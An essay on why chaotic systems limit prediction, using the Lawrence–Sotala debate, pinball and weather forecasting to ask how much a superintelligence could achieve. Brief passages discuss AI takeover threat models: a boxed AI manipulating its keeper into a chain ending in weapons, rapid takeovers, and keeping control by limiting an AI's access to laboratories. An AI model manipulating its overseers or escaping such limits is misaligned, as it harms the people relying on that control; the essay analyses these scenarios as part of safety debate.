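# Acting well without foresight: limits to prediction in complex systems and what they mean for superintelligence

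## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Some systems follow fixed rules and still can't be forecast far ahead. A forecaster can say a good deal about tomorrow's weather but almost nothing about the weather on a particular afternoon two months away. Physicists, economists and computer scientists have each studied why this happens. More recently, it has come up in arguments about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. If nobody can predict the distant future, however intelligent they are, then more intelligence may help little beyond a certain point. But an agent that reacts quickly enough may not need to predict far ahead.

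Both views were stated clearly in an exchange that began in 2016, when Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, reviewed *Superintelligence* (2014). In that book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how machines might surpass people and what might follow. Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, replied to Lawrence in 2017 in the journal *Physica Scripta*.

### Lawrence's argument

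Bostrom's book does not define intelligence, so Lawrence (2016), in *Future of AI 6*, defines it as using information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task.

1. To choose well, an agent has to predict what each option would bring.
2. Nobody can simulate the world exactly, because the plausible scenarios multiply exponentially as one looks further ahead. Agents therefore rely on simplified models.
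3. Whatever a model leaves out makes its predictions wrong by some unknown amount. The error accumulates over time, and shrinking it takes exponentially more computation.
4. Past some point the future is therefore "too misty to compute", and more computing power does not help.
5. So there is a limit to how intelligent any agent can usefully be.

Lawrence compares this with machine tools. Lathes and milling machines have long been more precise than the human hand, but they will never be infinitely precise.

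The last step is doubtful because useless long-range predictions limit only the decisions that depend on them. An agent that can revise a decision next week may need to predict only a week ahead. The argument also doesn't establish where the limit is. Lawrence agrees with Bostrom that it is probably far above human intelligence, and doubts only that the results will be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests.

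His practical advice is also milder than his argument suggests, and it goes some way towards Sotala's answer. He writes that an intelligent agent responds to uncertainty by suspending judgement and gathering data, then acts when the time left and the costs force a decision. When discussing how governments might steer AI research, he adds that a controller has to be both more intelligent and more reactive where chance plays a part.

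Later writers have argued the case more forcefully. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that some abilities have hard limits, and the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have made a related argument about long-term plans. Guinn (2020) puts the case most bluntly in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, concluding that superintelligent machines might plan only slightly better than people do, if at all.

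### Sotala's reply

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala begins by conceding that it is "surely impossible" for an AI to make a single plan that covers every possibility, and that readers are right to reject the picture of superintelligence as a fictional mastermind.

1. Prediction has limits, but nothing shows that humans are close to them. The width of the birth canal, the brain's appetite for energy and the speed of neurons all hold human intelligence down. It would be an odd coincidence if they held it exactly where more intelligence stops paying.
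2. Intelligence is skill at learning, from few observations, which actions serve one's goals. The agent acts, observes the result and acts again.
3. Human experts mostly work this way. They recognise a situation and know what to do, and they run short mental simulations when it is unfamiliar.
4. An AI could run larger simulations, hold more in working memory and learn faster.
5. So an AI without a master plan could still adapt to new situations, and react to them faster than its human adversaries.

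The analogy is with games. In most games, an expert cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move, but beats a novice by adapting better as the game develops. Sotala adds in a footnote that a superintelligence would probably act through complex plans that it constantly revised.

To support the claim about experts, Sotala draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely quiet and too hot for a small fire. The lieutenant could not explain this, so he ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he had not known was there. He had not predicted the collapse, but he noticed that his expectations were failing while there was still time to leave.

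One rescue is weak evidence, because nobody collects stories of lieutenants who withdrew for no reason. Sotala's own survey of the research also reports that expertise develops only where practice brings feedback, and that the psychologist James Shanteau listed whole professions, including stock brokers and intelligence analysts, in which experts perform badly. Sotala answers that feedback need not come from live experience. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up, and an AI could use the written record of human life in the same way. That seems right for situations people have recorded often, but it is less convincing for ones that have never occurred before.

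Sotala also weakened his claims between drafts. In the 2016 preprint, he concluded that the limits of prediction hardly constrain AI's capabilities in practice, and that takeovers within days or weeks remained plausible. In the revised version, he claims "a reasonable chance" that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains. By then the two men's positions are fairly close. Both accept that there is a limit to how far ahead an agent can predict, and both reject the idea of a master plan. They still disagree about how much power an agent can have without long-range foresight or such a plan.

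### Four obstacles to forecasting

Lawrence's "mist" has several sources, and they respond differently to more intelligence.

Error growth is the one with the cleanest mathematics. In a chaotic system the behaviour follows fixed rules, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. An initial error δ₀ becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the error growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast fails when the error reaches the largest value Δ that its user can tolerate. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the formula in Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues' review *Predictability* (2001):

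T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

When Δ is the error of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the long-run average, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which the forecast is no better than the baseline.

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors double every two days, the error growth rate λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and a measurement ten times as accurate extends the horizon by (ln 10)/λ, or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, so a millionfold improvement adds about 40. Halving λ would double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system, and better instruments don't change it.

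In Guinn's numerical example, an object's position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. If an observer measures the starting point to within one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast is off by more than half after 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times finer, the error takes 74 seconds to grow that large. Even with a measurement at the Planck length, the smallest distance that Guinn allows any measurement to resolve, it takes only about three times as long as with the first measurement.

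The formula is only a guide, because it strictly describes infinitesimal errors over very long times. In real systems, the growth rate varies with the starting state and the size of the error. Rules of thumb need even more care. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) repeats the convention that meaningful prediction ends after two or three Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ). By the formula, this holds only if the tolerable error is 7 to 20 times the initial one. Guinn's first forecast started from a far better measurement and lasted about 27 Lyapunov times.

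Combinatorial explosion can occur without any uncertainty. If an agent has ten options at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, and ten times as much computing power lets it search only one step further. Chess has this problem even though both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance. Guinn had the chess program Stockfish examine 100 mid-game positions with larger and larger searches, and compared its choices with the three best moves from a search of about 17 billion positions. By this measure, Stockfish did as well after searching 8 million positions as after a billion. Because the reference moves also came from Stockfish, the test measures what further searching adds to that program. It cannot rule out that a player who evaluates positions better would choose better moves.

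Missing data also limits prediction. No one could record the state of every molecule in a room, and no one knows the exact laws governing most systems. Often the missing fact is more ordinary, like the basement under the lieutenant's feet. This obstacle can disappear suddenly, as it would have if someone had glanced at the building's plans. Lawrence himself thought it conceivable in 2016 that machines could already predict people's behaviour better than people can, simply by having so much data and without any higher intelligence.

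The last obstacle to prediction is that other agents respond to forecasts. Boffetta and colleagues assume an observer outside the system, but an economist who publishes a forecast is part of the economy. Computer scientists call this problem performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a loop in which someone fits a model to the world and uses it, and the world changes in response. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's responses to a public prediction can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that there are forecasts that account for the response and still match outcomes on average, but they did not show how to find them.

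Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make calibrated forecasts however people react to them. When forecasts are calibrated, events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. But he also proves that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose bank depositors are so nervous that each bank fails with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is calibrated but doesn't tell anyone which banks will fail. If the forecaster had said zero, every bank would have survived and every forecast would have been right. The forecast is also an action here, because it affects whether banks fail. Rivals make prediction harder still, because they respond to what an agent does even if it publishes no forecasts.

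All four obstacles hinder the prediction of an exact outcome, but the statistics of many outcomes are often much easier to predict. An insurer can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. In Guinn's example, even a crude measurement is enough to establish that the position always stays between −2 and 2. Lawrence points out that scientists use different kinds of model for weather and climate, although the physical system is the same. However, Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

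### Plans, policies and feedback

A fixed plan is a sequence of actions that an agent chooses in advance for one expected future and carries out without looking at the results. Engineers call this open-loop control. An agent that uses feedback, or closed-loop control, chooses each action after observing the effects of earlier ones. It chooses according to a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. For example, a fixed plan for heating a house through January would need an hourly weather forecast for the month, but a policy of turning the heating on below 19 degrees needs no forecast.

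In principle, a policy could be a table with an entry for every contingency. That is the all-covering plan Sotala calls impossible, and combinatorial explosion makes it so. A practical policy instead computes each response when the situation arises. One common method is replanning, which engineers call model predictive control. The agent plans a short way ahead, takes the first step, observes the result, and plans again.

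Feedback can let an agent control a system beyond the prediction horizon that the formula gives. Let the delay d be the time between a change in the system and when the agent's response takes effect. During that time, an error grows by a factor of e^(λd). If errors double every two days, a delay of one day lets them grow 1.4-fold, and a delay of ten days lets them grow 32-fold. An agent that can cancel a 1.4-fold growth every day could keep the system near its target for years without forecasting more than a day ahead. To do this, it must be able to see the error, know which way to push, and push hard enough.

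Lawrence's conclusion therefore applies to fixed plans that run past the horizon, and Sotala's applies to agents whose delay is short compared with 1/λ. Which of them is right about superintelligence depends on how many of the important situations fall into each category, and a general argument cannot settle that.

### What counts as acting well

The disagreement is partly about how to measure intelligence. Guinn measures it by how far and how precisely an agent can predict, and on that measure enormous gains in computing power yield modest returns. Yet he grants that a machine that predicts the stock market five seconds ahead of its competitors can dominate trading, and that a chess player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games. Small advantages in foresight can therefore produce large advantages in results. *chaos alone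 is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum reply to the argument from chaos, extends this point to humanity as a whole, arguing that the limits are real but would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people. Guinn thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to do so, partly because people could use equally powerful tools of their own.

Acting well here means getting good results compared with rivals, or with what was achievable, given what the agent could have known. The last condition matters because a good decision can still turn out badly through bad luck. Sotala's preprint cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who class poker and warfare as highly uncertain fields in which the best moves still reliably raise the chance of success.

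Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways it can be small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no intelligence could do it well. In either case, a superintelligence could do only slightly better than the best humans. But if the winner takes everything, even a slight advantage can decide the contest.

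Lawrence notes that how long an agent should wait before acting depends on how much time it has, what resources the action would use, and how much harm a wrong decision would do. A thermostat that misjudges the temperature wastes a little gas, whereas the lieutenant would have lost his crew. So for a pinball table, a company or a war, we can ask what anyone can forecast and how far ahead, what an agent can observe and change in time, and how much harm a mistake would do.

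## Pinball: a game that cannot be predicted beyond twelve bounces

In pinball, the player launches a steel ball onto a sloping table and scores points when it hits targets on its way back down. The player presses buttons to swing two flippers, small bats at the bottom of the table, and loses the ball if it falls between them. The ball's motion follows simple laws and the player can see most of the table, yet nobody can predict where the ball will be a few seconds later. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how soon any forecast of the ball's path must fail. He wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, to show that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence.

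### The derivation

Heninger simplifies the table to three round disks near the top. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and they stand in an equilateral triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The surface is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces. The aim is to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible, and the player does nothing after the launch.

Now compare two launches that are identical except that the second ball travels along a parallel line, a tiny distance δ to one side.

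1. Let b be the distance by which the ball's line of travel misses the centre of the disk, and θ the angle between that line and the disk's surface normal at the point of contact. Then b = R sin θ, so shifting b by δ changes θ by δ/(R cos θ).
2. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives. Changing θ by some amount therefore turns the outgoing path by twice that amount, and the two balls leave in directions that differ by 2δ/(R cos θ).
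3. They travel at least a distance L before they reach another disk. By then they are at least 2Lδ/(R cos θ) apart.
4. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this distance is at least (2L/R)δ.

With Heninger's numbers 2L/R is 5, so each bounce makes the error at least five times as large. After n bounces:

δₙ ≥ 5ⁿ δ₀

Suppose the initial error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After eight bounces it is 0.04 mm, less than the width of a hair. After twelve it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk would miss it completely.

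The horizon formula applies here too, with bounces in place of time and ln 5 in place of λ, and better instruments help just as little. A camera accurate to 0.1 mm gives a usable forecast for about three bounces. Making it a million times as accurate, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more. If the ball moves at one metre per second, it crosses a gap in a twentieth of a second, so a forecast of twelve bounces covers only 0.6 seconds.

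Heninger says that an atom's width is a limit in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position is fixed more precisely. That limit is too strict. The principle would allow the starting position of an 80-gram pinball to be fixed more than ten million times more precisely than that before the uncertainty in velocity mattered over one gap. Heat, vibration and rough surfaces would prevent such a precise launch long before the uncertainty principle did. But the mistake makes little difference to his argument, since even ten million times the precision adds only about ten bounces.

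### From prediction to skill

Heninger claims that the limit on forecasting a chaotic system also limits a player's ability, because without a forecast nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently. He writes that a superintelligence with finer cameras and better machining might predict the ball better than people do after eight bounces, but that it would soon reach the same limit.

Nine days later, Heninger and Johnson made the general case against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 idea that a vast enough intellect, knowing the position of everything and all the forces at work, could calculate the whole future. They argue that even a superintelligence with as much memory and computing power as the laws of physics allow would get diminishing returns from its intelligence wherever a system is chaotic. Their main example is the human brain. Single neurons and small networks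 of them can behave chaotically, and if this makes some of what people do unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. Heninger and Johnson admit that nobody knows how much of the chaos in neurons reaches a person's behaviour.

A companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), contrasts pinball with chess, which leaves much room to play better than humans. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997. In pinball, no player can plan the next move if the ball bounces more than a few times before returning to the flippers.

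Heninger then raises an objection to his own argument. Some people are much better at pinball than others, which could not happen if it were a game of chance. He explains that professionals avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it carefully at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. He takes this as support for his view, since players improve by playing where the ball's motion is predictable. In a footnote, he adds that the result is a pretty boring game and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

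Catching the ball works so well because a ball at rest in the crook of a raised flipper lies in the same place however it got there, so the catch removes nearly all the error that has built up. The next shot adds only the error in the player's timing, and the walls of the ramp keep the ball on course even if the shot was slightly off. As a result, the error never goes through twelve bounces of fivefold growth.

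### Replies to Heninger

Heninger also posted his essay on a discussion forum, where the essayist Gwern Branwen attacked the step from prediction to skill, objecting that the derivation is about a ball that nobody touches, while skill is about what a player does to the ball. Heninger never calculates a highest possible score, for people or for anything else, and his conclusion would be the same if the limit had been 13 bounces or 1,200 instead of twelve.

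Branwen's simplest counterexample is an agent with two possible actions. One leads into an environment that is unpredictable a single step ahead, and the other always gives the largest reward available. The best agent takes the second action every time and learns nothing about the environment behind the first. So it can't be a general law that agents do badly when their surroundings are hard to predict. The counterexample is sound, but it doesn't show how often the world offers an action like the second.

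He also claimed that speed of control, quality of prediction and power to intervene can substitute for one another. Heninger's own table shows how. Suppose a player could push the ball at any moment. A person takes about a fifth of a second to respond. At one metre per second, the ball bounces four times before the person can act, and an error grows at least 625-fold. To keep the ball within a centimetre of its intended path, the person would have to measure its position to within about 0.016 millimetres and forecast four bounces ahead. A device that responds in five milliseconds acts after a tenth of a bounce, when the error has grown by less than a fifth on average, so its measurement could be wrong by 8 millimetres.

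More power to intervene has a similar effect. Another reader pointed out that an electromagnet could drag the ball wherever the player wanted, and Branwen added that anyone who cared only about the score could open the cabinet and change it. Both are cheating under the rules of pinball, which exist to keep the game interesting, but most practical problems have no rule against adding new ways to control the outcome.

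Table tennis is a real example of the trade. The Los Angeles Times article *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) describes Ace, a Sony robot arm that has beaten some elite players. Nine cameras surround the court, and the system measures the ball's spin by tracking the logo printed on it. Sony's researchers deliberately kept the robot's speed and reach close to those of a trained athlete. Michael Spranger, president of Sony AI, said it would otherwise be "very easy" to build a superhuman machine that could suck in the ball and shoot it back faster than anyone could return it. With enough speed, such a machine would hardly need tactics. But speed helps only when there is some way to act, and even a pinball player with perfect reflexes can only nudge the machine while the ball is at the top of the table.

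Several readers thought that the highest possible score was irrelevant, because an AI only has to beat people. If the best human player never became tired or distracted and could time each flip exactly, that player would win almost every tournament, even without reaching a perfect score. AI Impacts makes a similar concession, that an AI could outplay people by reacting faster or avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. If faster reactions or better choices of shot can raise the score, then human players are not near the highest score that chaos allows.

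Another objection was that the argument applies equally to people, who can't forecast chaotic systems either. If that were enough to make long-range success impossible, humanity could not have achieved most of what it has. The argument would limit superintelligence alone only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. Nobody has shown this, and anyone who expects science and engineering to keep progressing already doubts it. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that people are close to the best possible performance at some particular tasks. That may well be true, but only a study of each task can settle it.

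One reader defended Heninger on different grounds, arguing that even a perfect reasoner can't get more information from a measurement than it contains, and can act only through its equipment. A robot playing pinball can send only a limited number of commands per second, each far coarser than an atom's width. In the board game Go, the best possible player would still lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. The reader concluded that an AI would need laboratories and many experiments to develop a dangerous new technology, and that people could therefore keep control of AI by limiting its access to them.

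Branwen replied that such limits exist but that nobody knows in advance where they lie. In Go without handicap stones, the limit turned out to be far above human play. He seems right, but a modest version of the defence still holds. If measurements and equipment set the limit, an agent's power depends partly on which cameras, laboratories and machines people let it use, though a cleverer agent will make better use of whatever it gets. The amount of information an agent needs varies greatly between systems.

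### How people and machines actually play

The best-documented feat of endurance doesn't support Branwen's other claim, that professionals can go for literally days without losing a ball and are stopped mainly by fatigue. Guinness World Records' *Longest marathon playing pinball* credits Andrew Robishaw with 62 hours and 21 minutes on a *Stranger Things* machine in September 2023. He played a long series of games and lost balls throughout, as he explains in an interview, Kineticist's *Drew Robishaw Broke the Pinball Playing Record at 48 Hours*. He had set the machine to give him ten balls per game instead of the usual three, and he earned five minutes of rest for every hour of play. He reached the final stage of the game only once. Fatigue did end the attempt, because he had begun to black out for seconds at a time.

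The same interview has a better example for Branwen. Robishaw and his friends had watched Eric Stone, who has won several world championships, spend "countless hours" on a single game of *Bride of Pinbot*, and they wondered whether anyone kept a record for the longest game. Nobody in the interview gives a figure. But Branwen's argument doesn't depend on games that last for days, because a ball that stays in play for one minute lasts a hundred times as long as Heninger's twelve bounces, and good players routinely manage that.

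Machines have also learned to play a version of pinball. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* a system that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen images and the score. Its best result relative to a human player was on *Video Pinball*, where it averaged about 42,700 points. This was about two and a half times the 17,300 points scored by a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. On the researchers' scale, where random play counts as 0 per cent and the tester as 100, the system scored 2,539 per cent. This percentage overstates its advantage because the tester did barely better than random play, which earned about 16,300 points.

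The result is relevant because the system chose its moves without ever computing the path of the ball. About fifteen times a second, it used the last four frames to estimate how many points each joystick action would lead to on average, and took the action with the highest estimate. Points counted for less the further off they were, and those seven seconds away had about a third of the weight of immediate ones. This kind of estimate is an evaluation, which rates how good a position is instead of calculating what follows from it. Averages over many possible paths can sometimes be learned even when no single path can be predicted, and the system needed only the averages to choose an action.

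By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 was averaging about 990,000 points, more than twenty times the 2015 score. The best human score on record is about 89 million, although that player had no time limit and Agent57 had to stop after half an hour. Each of these results showed that the one before it could be beaten.

An Atari game is an easier test than a real table, however, because the ball exists only inside a program and follows exactly the same path whenever the starting state and inputs are the same. The results therefore show that a player can do well without forecasting the path, but they don't show how much a real table's imperfections would hurt its play. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) brought the test partly into the physical world by building a robot that works an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera films the screen. They showed that algorithms can learn directly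 on the robot, but also that small differences between the conditions in which a policy learned and those in which it later played could make its play significantly worse. On an actual pinball table, the program must also follow a fast steel ball and move the flippers in time, as the University of Alberta explains in an article about Adam Metcalf, a student who took on the task with a camera above the machine.

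### Where the argument fails

Heninger defends his simplified table by pointing out that a real one is more complicated and so even harder to predict. That is a fair argument about prediction but not about skill, because his simplifications also removed the flippers. On his table the player's whole plan is a single launch, and skill is limited because no launcher can reliably produce a long run of bounces. On a real table the player gets the ball back every few seconds and can start again. To apply the same limit there, Heninger would have to assume that good play requires sending the ball through a dozen unpredictable bounces, and his own description of professionals contradicts this.

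The layout of the table matters more than he acknowledges. Professionals can avoid the disks because designers put valuable ramps elsewhere. If the only valuable target lay among the disks, and the ball had to bounce twenty times to reach it, no player could hit it on purpose. A superintelligence could only take many shots and improve the odds on each. So chaos does limit what a superintelligence can achieve when it can neither avoid the chaos nor intervene partway through.

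The calculation also rules out one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes an AI, shut in a box, that says something to its keeper and so slightly changes the tone in which the keeper speaks to the next person. This starts a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan that from a single remark, because errors would overwhelm the plan before the chain was complete. The calculation is much less reassuring about an AI that can keep talking to people and adjust what it says as events unfold.

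Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024) argues that recognising chaos saves time and money, because it rules out many solutions before anyone tries to build them. One can seldom be certain that a physical system is chaotic, but one can check whether the equations behind a proposed solution are, and the real system is unlikely to be simpler than its equations. An engineer asked for a launcher that can place a ball after twenty bounces can cite Heninger's calculation to refuse, and suggest adding a flipper to redirect the ball instead.

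## Weather forecasts: how far ahead they can reach

Forecasters observe the atmosphere without trying to change it, so their skill lies entirely in prediction. They first combine measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations into a picture of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A computer model then calculates how the atmosphere will change from there. The climate physicist Tim Palmer writes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that the best global physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and treat the air inside each box as uniform.

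### Why finer measurements buy less and less time

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model of chaos with three equations. Errors in it grow exponentially, so the horizon formula applies, and with good enough instruments a forecaster could predict as far ahead as they liked. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere is harder to predict. He proposed that some fluids have a finite prediction horizon, however small the starting errors. Palmer calls this "the real butterfly effect", because it is what Lorenz had in mind when he asked in the title of a 1972 talk whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

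Air moves on many scales at once. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain eddies. Forecast errors in the position and strength of the large system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Because these motions affect one another, an error that starts in an eddy eventually reaches the whole system. Palmer illustrates this with a model whose only flaw is that it ignores what happens inside its grid boxes.

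1. Suppose the model forecasts large weather systems well for T = 7 days.
2. Halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors start at a smaller scale and need time to spread up to the old one. If they grow twice as fast there, this adds only T/2, or 3.5 days.
3. Halve the boxes again, and the gain is T/4, or 1.75 days.
4. Even after infinitely many halvings, the total is finite:

T + T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + ... = 2T = 14 days

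The first few increases in a weather model's resolution extend its forecasts the most. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reckoned that a model with half the resolution might run ten times as fast, so halving the size of the grid boxes would take about ten times as much computing power. Halving it three times would take about a thousand times as much and extend the forecast from 7 days to 13.1. After that, all the computing power in the universe could add less than one more day.

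The factor of one half is only an illustration. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) describes how the meteorologist Douglas Lilly built a series of this kind from the time eddies take to turn over. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over, which makes the total 2.7T. Any fixed factor below 1 gives a finite total. But if energy falls off steeply enough as the motions get smaller, small eddies turn over no faster than large ones, so every halving adds another T and there is no limit. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid motion set a finite limit.

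In 1969 Lorenz calculated that individual clouds could be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. In 1975 he wrote that even if forecasters measured the large-scale weather perfectly, the small motions they missed would, within a day or so, put errors of about one degree and one metre per second into the large-scale temperatures and winds. Those errors would then double every three days, as if they had been there from the start. At that rate, an error of one metre per second becomes 16 metres per second in twelve days. Growth slows as errors get large, so the forecast would last somewhat longer than this suggests, and Lorenz put the absolute limit at "a few weeks".

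### Where the two-week figure came from

The two-week limit, often credited to Lorenz, came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues on whether a worldwide system of weather observations was feasible. They ran a model built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa in Los Angeles from two slightly different starting states and measured how quickly the results separated, which became the usual method, as Lorenz (1982) explains. Errors doubled every five days, growing about sevenfold over two weeks. The two-week figure was therefore ordinary error growth, extrapolated from one early model. On that reasoning alone, better measurements could have extended the limit, but three years later Lorenz gave a reason why they might not.

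Estimates of the limit already varied in the 1960s. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes results from the 1966 work in which all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere vanished after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error. In *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller recalls showing Charney a plot in which the error levelled off at about three weeks. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" in another 1969 study. *Exploring the Origin* compares the limit to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both are reasonable extrapolations rather than laws of physics.

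By 1975, larger models had errors that doubled every two to four days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) summarises more recent estimates of how far ahead forecasts can reach, which still fall around two or three weeks. A 2019 study found that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. When researchers run a detailed model twice from nearly identical starting conditions, so that flaws in the model play no part, the two runs differ as much as they ever will after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages over many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days, because random errors partly cancel.

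Errors in the large weather patterns, rather than Lorenz's barrier, probably limit forecasts today. Palmer explains that weather observations are typically tens of kilometres apart, so errors at the scale of a few kilometres are almost as large as they can get before the forecast begins. After that, mainly the errors in the large patterns grow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and likewise concluded that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of local weather. Forecasters can still predict further ahead by measuring the large patterns better, but the barrier will matter more as those errors shrink.

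### Waiting for the same weather twice

In analogue forecasting, a forecaster finds a past day when the weather looked like today's and predicts that the same thing will happen next, without using equations. The method fails because there are too many possible weather patterns for the records to contain a close enough match. In 1994 Huug van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two patterns that match across the Northern Hemisphere to within the error of the observations, according to *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014). That is about 10²⁰ times the age of the universe, which is about 10¹⁰ years.

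A simple calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose the weather has n independent features, and each has a one in ten chance of matching on any given day. Then all of them match about once in 10ⁿ days. That is about 3 × 10³⁰ years for 33 features, but less than three years for three. The method can therefore work only when few features have to match.

Looser matches are easy to find but less useful to a forecaster. In September 2014, forecasters wanted to know whether an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would develop. The sea temperature had behaved similarly in six earlier years on record, but only three of them had led to an El Niño.

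### How forty years of records can be enough

AI models trained on about forty years of records now forecast the weather very well, even though the 10³⁰-year estimate made it seem hopeless to do so from past data alone. Two of the best known are Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind. Each is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later. Feeding the output back in gives the next step, so a network with a 24-hour step produces a ten-day forecast in ten steps.

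Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give several reasons why the old estimate was so far off. An analogue forecaster copies what happened after the closest match, while a neural network fits a smooth rule to all the examples and can apply it to a state nobody has recorded. The network can also apply what it learns in one place to another, since similar storms develop in much the same way in different oceans. Forty years of six-hourly records provide only about 58,000 maps, but each contains weather from every region of the Earth.

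Combinatorial explosion makes it unworkable to forecast by looking up whole states of the atmosphere, but it is much less of a problem for a forecaster who learns how the parts of the atmosphere affect each other.

The networks still depend on physics-based models, though, and their forecasts would get worse if those models did. Most of the networks train on ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that AI forecasts also generally start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based model helped to produce.

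### Forecasts without the butterfly effect

The third reason that Hassanzadeh and colleagues give starts from something the networks get wrong. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig, of the German Aerospace Center, ran pairs of forecasts from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in the observations. These tiny differences grew explosively at small scales in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. The network is still chaotic, with errors that double about once a day, but very small errors grow no faster than larger ones.

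Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, concluded that four newer models designed to produce many possible forecasts also reproduce the fast early growth poorly. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because it comes from a single starting date, and in three of the models the small-scale differences had already reached full size by the first step, so they had no room to grow. Only the fourth model, NeuralGCM, started with differences small enough to show the fast growth, and it did not show it.

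Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with grid boxes about 31 km wide, and the networks usually train on snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart, so the data leave out most small, fast motions. To test this explanation, the researchers used Lorenz's toy model of the atmosphere, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small motions. They trained twelve networks of identical design, varying only whether the data included all the variables or just the slow ones, and how far apart in time the samples were.

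The network with complete data behaved much like the toy atmosphere, and tiny errors grew explosively. Its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network with the least data, which was given only the slow variables at long intervals. That network's error growth rate λ was about one-eighth of the true one. It had learned how the fast motions affect the slow ones on average, so it didn't have to follow each fast motion and pick up its errors.

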